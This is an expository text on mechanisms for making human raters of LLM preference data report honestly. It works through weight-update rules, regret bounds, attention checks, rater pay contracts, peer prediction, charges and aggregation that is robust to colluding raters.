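Hao and Duan proposed in 2024 to judge raters by what happens after they answer. In each round, rater $i$ reports a probability $r_{ij}$ that the first output in pair $j$ is better. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the language model on it with DPO, and later observes an outcome $o_j$, which is 1 if customers turn out to prefer the first output and 0 otherwise. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, and after a round of $m$ pairs the weight changes to

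$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij}-o_j)^2\Big),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce the weight.

The squared error makes honesty the best policy for a rater who wants as much total weight as possible. If a rater believes that the outcome will be 1 with probability $q$, the expected squared error of reporting $r$ is

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

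which is smallest at $r=q$. A rater who is 70 percent sure expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. With five raters and 500 rounds, the recommended step size is about 0.05. After 100 rounds of such exaggeration, a rater would have about 61 percent of the weight of an honest rater with the same beliefs.

Many plausible rules lack this property. In an example from the successor paper by Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a rater gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60 percent sure expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, but a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more.

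Hao and Duan also prove that Hedge, a standard online-learning rule, rewards exaggeration. Hedge multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{squared error}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta=1$, a rater who is 70 percent sure does best by reporting about 81 percent. But the incentive almost disappears at the small learning rates normally used. With 50 raters and 500 rounds, the paper's formula gives $\eta=0.083$, and that rater's best report is 70.7 percent even if each round has only one pair. In the paper's simulations, Hedge's average regret does not fall as the number of rounds grows. The incentive is too small to explain this, so the simulated raters probably exaggerated far more than was in their interest.

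### How fast do the weights find the best rater?

Regret is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the single best rater, whom the developer could identify only afterwards. For $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that their rule's regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Averaging all raters equally has no such guarantee, because an accurate rater never gains influence over the others.

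The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of raters and rounds. Hao and Duan give weekly updates as an example of a round. At that rate, with 40 raters, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT, the bound on average regret would take about 6,600 weeks, or 127 years, to fall to 0.05. For comparison, always reporting 50 percent gives an average squared error of 0.25. The bound is a worst case, and the weights usually separate faster.

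A more accurate newcomer may also need many rounds to overtake an established rater. Hao and Duan prove an upper bound on this time. In the example with five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is about 430 rounds if the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 lower.

The rule is designed to match the best single rater, which is a modest target if several raters are good. Three independent raters with accuracy 0.8 are right about 90 percent of the time by majority vote, but the regret bound only guarantees performance about as good as one of them alone. In the long run, the rule can also give nearly all the weight to one person. In a 2026 simulation with five raters, the best one ended up with more than 90 percent of the total weight.

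That simulation was an easy test because the best rater's reports were within 0.1 of the outcome, while the next best missed by 0.45 to 0.55, about as far off as always reporting 50 percent. In a harder setting, the developer heard from only one rater per round, chosen with probability proportional to the rater's weight. A modified rule needed 2,500 rounds to raise the best rater's share to nearly 80 percent. Hao and Duan prove that the modified rule also encourages honest reports and has regret of order $\sqrt T$.

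In the 2024 simulations, the prompts came from Reddit posts, but the raters' preferences and the outcomes were random numbers. These tests show that the weights follow accuracy, but they don't show how people respond to the rule.

The 2026 paper adds an experiment with real radio measurements. Several receivers estimated whether a WiFi channel was busy, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on the combined estimates. The new rule had the highest win rate of the methods compared. The win rate was the share of test prompts that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong, so it didn't count prompts where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Answers could be checked against a clear truth because the channel was either busy or not.

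### What if there is no outcome to observe?

For most comparisons of chatbot answers, nobody later finds out which answer was correct. The developer could ask a customer which output they prefer, but the rule would then reward raters for predicting customers' preferences instead of reporting their own. Suppose customers divide into the same two camps as the raters, 60 to 40, with the same 10 percent slip rate. On a contested pair, 58 percent of customers will choose camp A's favourite, so a camp B rater who wants to keep their weight should report 58 percent for the output they like less. Hao and Duan's proof treats a rater's preference as their belief about the outcome, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

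Hao and Duan prove that, under the rule, a rater's best report differs from the honest one by at most $\epsilon$ if each outcome is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, independently of the reports. For example, if outcomes are wrong 10 percent of the time, a rater who is 90 percent sure does best to report 82 percent.

A label inferred by Dawid–Skene doesn't meet that condition, because its errors depend on the reports. In the two-camp example, the weighted vote gives camp A's choice on 98.5 percent of contested pairs, so a camp B rater judged against that label should report 98.5 percent for camp A's choice. Raters could also make the label meaningless by all reporting 100 percent for whichever output came first. The inferred label would then always agree with them and nobody would lose any weight, while honest raters who are 80 percent sure would have an average squared error of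 0.16 even if the label were always right.

The 2026 paper includes a proof that EM-based weights encourage conformity. Suppose ten raters each start with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, and nine of them choose output A. The tenth thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is better. If that rater answers B, the E-step credits them with about 0.001 of a correct answer, while answering A earns almost full credit.

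The proof covers less than this example suggests. It defines an honest rater as one who picks each answer with probability equal to their belief in it, so someone who is 70 percent sure of A and always answers A counts as dishonest. The incentive to conform is a real problem only for raters who think the majority is probably wrong. The proof that EM has high regret uses one rater who is always right and others who are always wrong, the most extreme case of the sign ambiguity.

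When the label is inferred, honesty can still be a rater's best choice if the other raters are honest, everyone is answering the same question, and no rater has much effect on the label, but the rule itself no longer ensures any of this.

### Checking and paying raters

Careless raters may be trying to save effort rather than influence anything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a company can detect carelessness and pay raters to be careful. In their model, a rater attends to a share $\eta$ of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest.

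Checking a rater's answers against an expert's on some of the same pairs works badly when people's preferences vary. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the same output in each pair, and the expert and an attentive rater both answer like random members of the population. They agree on 58 percent of pairs if the rater always pays attention, and on 56.4 percent if the rater pays attention 80 percent of the time and guesses at random otherwise. Telling these two cases apart with a 5 percent chance of error in each case takes about 10,000 pairs. If 95 percent of people prefer the same output, it takes about 190.

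Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the number of expert checks needed for four preference datasets. For data from PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, even a perfectly informed expert would need roughly 100 to 500 samples per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear-cut. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to check several hundred of a rater's 1,000 weekly answers could hire those experts to do the rating instead.

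They propose asking raters some questions twice instead. If an attentive rater repeats an answer 95 percent of the time, a rater who pays attention to 80 percent of pairs repeats it 86 percent of the time. About 110 repeated pairs are then enough for the test above, however much people disagree. Repeating questions also treats the two camps equally, whereas an expert from camp A would agree much less often with a careful rater from camp B than with one from camp A.

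The calculation assumes that a rater who pays attention to a pair does so both times it appears. If the rater instead has an independent 80 percent chance of paying attention each time, the two answers match only 79 percent of the time, and the company would estimate attention at 64 percent. A bigger problem is that a careless rater may not click at random. Someone who always chooses the longer output will be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

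Liu and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the checks. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra amount if a rater passes enough of them, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share passed. Raters choose how careful to be by weighing expected pay against effort. The researchers compare each contract with the ideal case where the company can observe raters' attention directly.

With $n$ checks per rater, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the best bonus contract and to $1/n$ under the best linear contract, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 25 checks to 100 reduces the loss to about 42 percent of its earlier size under the bonus contract and to 25 percent under the linear one. The loss arises because raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them more to make up for the chance that a careful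 rater misses the bonus through bad luck.

Improving the checks has the same effect as adding more of them. In the example where 70 percent of people prefer the same output, if the company wants raters to be attentive 80 percent of the time, one repeated question is worth about 65 expert checks.

If raters don't mind risk, a linear contract achieves the ideal result with any number of checks, but it can require impossible payments from raters to the company. With the effort cost that Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, and raters who repeat 95 percent of attentive answers, the company would set the slope at 0.64 and the base pay at −0.44 to get 80 percent attention. The rater's average pay would be about 0.12, but a rater who failed every check would owe the company 0.44, almost four times the average pay.

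Liu and colleagues tested the contracts on simulated raters, using preference datasets to set how informative the checks were. They didn't pay real raters under the two contracts, so the results don't show whether people would read more carefully or find an easier way to pass the checks.

### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their answers with one another, so it needs no experts and no repeated questions. If it paid for agreement alone, raters could earn the full amount by always choosing the first output. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. A rater earns one unit for matching a partner on a pair they both judged, and loses one unit if the rater's answer on one pair matches the partner's answer on a different pair.

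The table shows the expected pay per shared pair for two raters who use the same strategy. Each output is equally likely to be the better one, and honest raters have accuracy 0.8.

| Strategy of both raters | Match on the shared pair | Match on different pairs | Pay for agreement alone | Dasgupta–Ghosh pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
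| Always choose the first output | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the longer output | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

It is still an equilibrium for both raters to always click on the first output, since neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, but it now pays nothing. If both raters reverse every answer, they earn the same as they would by answering honestly, so the payment has the same sign ambiguity as the estimators.

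The last row shows a more serious limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest rating is the highest-paying equilibrium, but they assume that an item's quality is the only thing raters can both respond to. Real raters can also see length, formatting and word order. Two raters who both choose the longer output would earn nearly three times as much as two honest raters, with much less work.

In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to more than two answers, for instance a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Their version also rewards raters who give different answers that tend to occur together, such as "much better" and "slightly better". In their model, no strategy earns more than honest rating, and strategies that ignore the item earn strictly less. Their version has the same difficulty with shared habits.

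These payments also penalise raters in the minority for answering honestly. In the two-camp example, suppose the company pairs each rater with one of the other nine at random. An honest camp A rater earns 0.235 per shared pair, and an equally careful camp B rater earns 0.192. If the camp B rater votes with camp A on contested pairs, they earn 0.256, a third more than by voting honestly. The proofs don't apply here because the raters have no common truth to report. Pairing people only within their own camp would remove the penalty, but the company would have to know who belongs to each camp, and raters might then change their answers to join the better-paid one.

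### Raters who care about the trained model

The methods above reward raters with weight or money, but they protect much less against someone willing to pay to change the model.

Under Hao and Duan's rule, suppose a rater believes there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer the first output in every pair, but reports 0 for all of them. With a step size of 0.05, the rater ends one round with about 2.5 percent less weight than if they had reported honestly. In a group of five with equal weights, the false reports lower the combined preference by 14 percentage points. A rater loses nothing by misreporting in the last round, because no later weights depend on it. The penalty for misreporting is not much larger under peer prediction. With an honest partner of accuracy 0.8, reversing one answer reduces the rater's pay by 0.36 units on average, or 3.6 cents if a unit is ten cents. A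 rater who consistently reverses their answers on one subject would pass Liu and colleagues' repeated questions and lose no pay.

Taking the median of the reports protects better than averaging against raters who want to move the result. Suppose five raters report 20, 30, 60, 70 and 90 percent for an output. The median is 60 and the average is 54. If the last rater exaggerates to 100, the average rises to 56 but the median stays at 60. For a single question, no rater can bring the median closer to their own view by misreporting.

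Hao and Duan nevertheless prove in 2024 that the median is not truthful. This doesn't contradict the result that it is truthful, because raters in their model have a different goal. They gain weight only if their own report is the median, so they may all settle on the same arbitrary number to have an equal chance of being chosen. The later paper cites the classic result that the median is truthful, yet its conclusion lists the median among the untruthful methods. Its formal result on the median concerns only accuracy, which suffers because the median gives the best rater no extra influence. When each rater chooses between A and B, the median is the same as the majority vote. If six raters prefer A and four prefer B, the median is always A unless someone answers by mistake.

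Park and colleagues instead charge raters, who report how strongly they favour each answer. Each rater's satisfaction is measured by how close the combined opinion is to their own, minus the charge. Park and colleagues design the charges so that raters do best by reporting honestly, and prove that the combined opinion maximises the group's total satisfaction.

Charges can do this through a standard method from auction theory, in which each rater pays for the loss their report imposes on the others. Suppose three people favour an answer by 90, 30 and 30 percent, and the developer takes the average, 50 percent. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that average and their own opinion.

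| First rater reports | Combined opinion | First rater's own loss | Charge | Total cost to the first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 50% | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 100% | 53% | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.243 |

The first rater would gain by exaggerating if there were no charge, but with the charge, exaggerating costs slightly more than it gains. The honest dissenter still pays 0.08, while each of the others pays 0.02. Although the charge is for influence rather than error, it takes the most money from people whose opinions differ from the rest. The developer could return some of this money through a flat payment that doesn't depend on the answers.

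Such charges are hard to use with paid workers. The developer must know how much a change in the combined opinion is worth in money to each rater. Two raters can also still gain by coordinating their reports. Hao and Duan also object that payment schemes involve complicated billing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without charges, any strategyproof method for training on several raters' preferences must, in the worst case, produce a model that performs $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of raters. They therefore propose an approximately strategyproof method, which takes a cautious median of the rewards estimated from each rater. Its performance approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided the comparisons cover the relevant outputs.

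### Tolerating arbitrary raters

A developer can also limit the damage dishonest raters can do, instead of trying to make every rater honest. Fang and colleagues proposed two defences against their own attack on continuous ratings and reported that both substantially reduced the errors it caused. Attackers may adapt to a defence once they know about it, so a proof that covers every strategy is more reassuring than a test against one attack.

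In 2018, Matthäus Kleindessner and Pranjal Awasthi proved that their algorithm for the one-coin model recovers the raters' error rates even if almost half of the raters answer arbitrarily, including in perfect coordination, provided that the rest follow the model. The ordinary spectral method could fail with five colluders among 25 raters. The limit of one half makes sense because a coordinated majority could imitate an honest one exactly.

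With some outside help, a developer can tolerate even more dishonest raters. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar showed this in 2016 for a crowd that rates the quality of individual items. A manager also rates a few items personally, and wants to select nearly all the good ones while letting in only a small fraction $\epsilon$ of bad ones. The honest raters may be a minority, because the manager's ratings can show which group to believe, much as gold questions do. Apart from constants and logarithms, the work required is

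$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ratings by the manager}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings by each rater},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the share of honest raters and $\beta$ the share of good items. These numbers don't grow with the size of the crowd or the dataset. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, however, the formulas give 200 ratings by the manager and 160,000 by each rater, so the theorem shows that the task is possible without offering a practical budget.

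These two guarantees don't depend on what dishonest raters want, so they cover people who seek pay, weight or a different model. But under both, anyone who departs from the honest group's standard counts as potentially dishonest. In the two-camp example, camp B makes up 40 percent of the raters, which is below Kleindessner and Awasthi's limit, so their guarantee protects the estimates for camp A from any answers camp B gives, even sincere ones.
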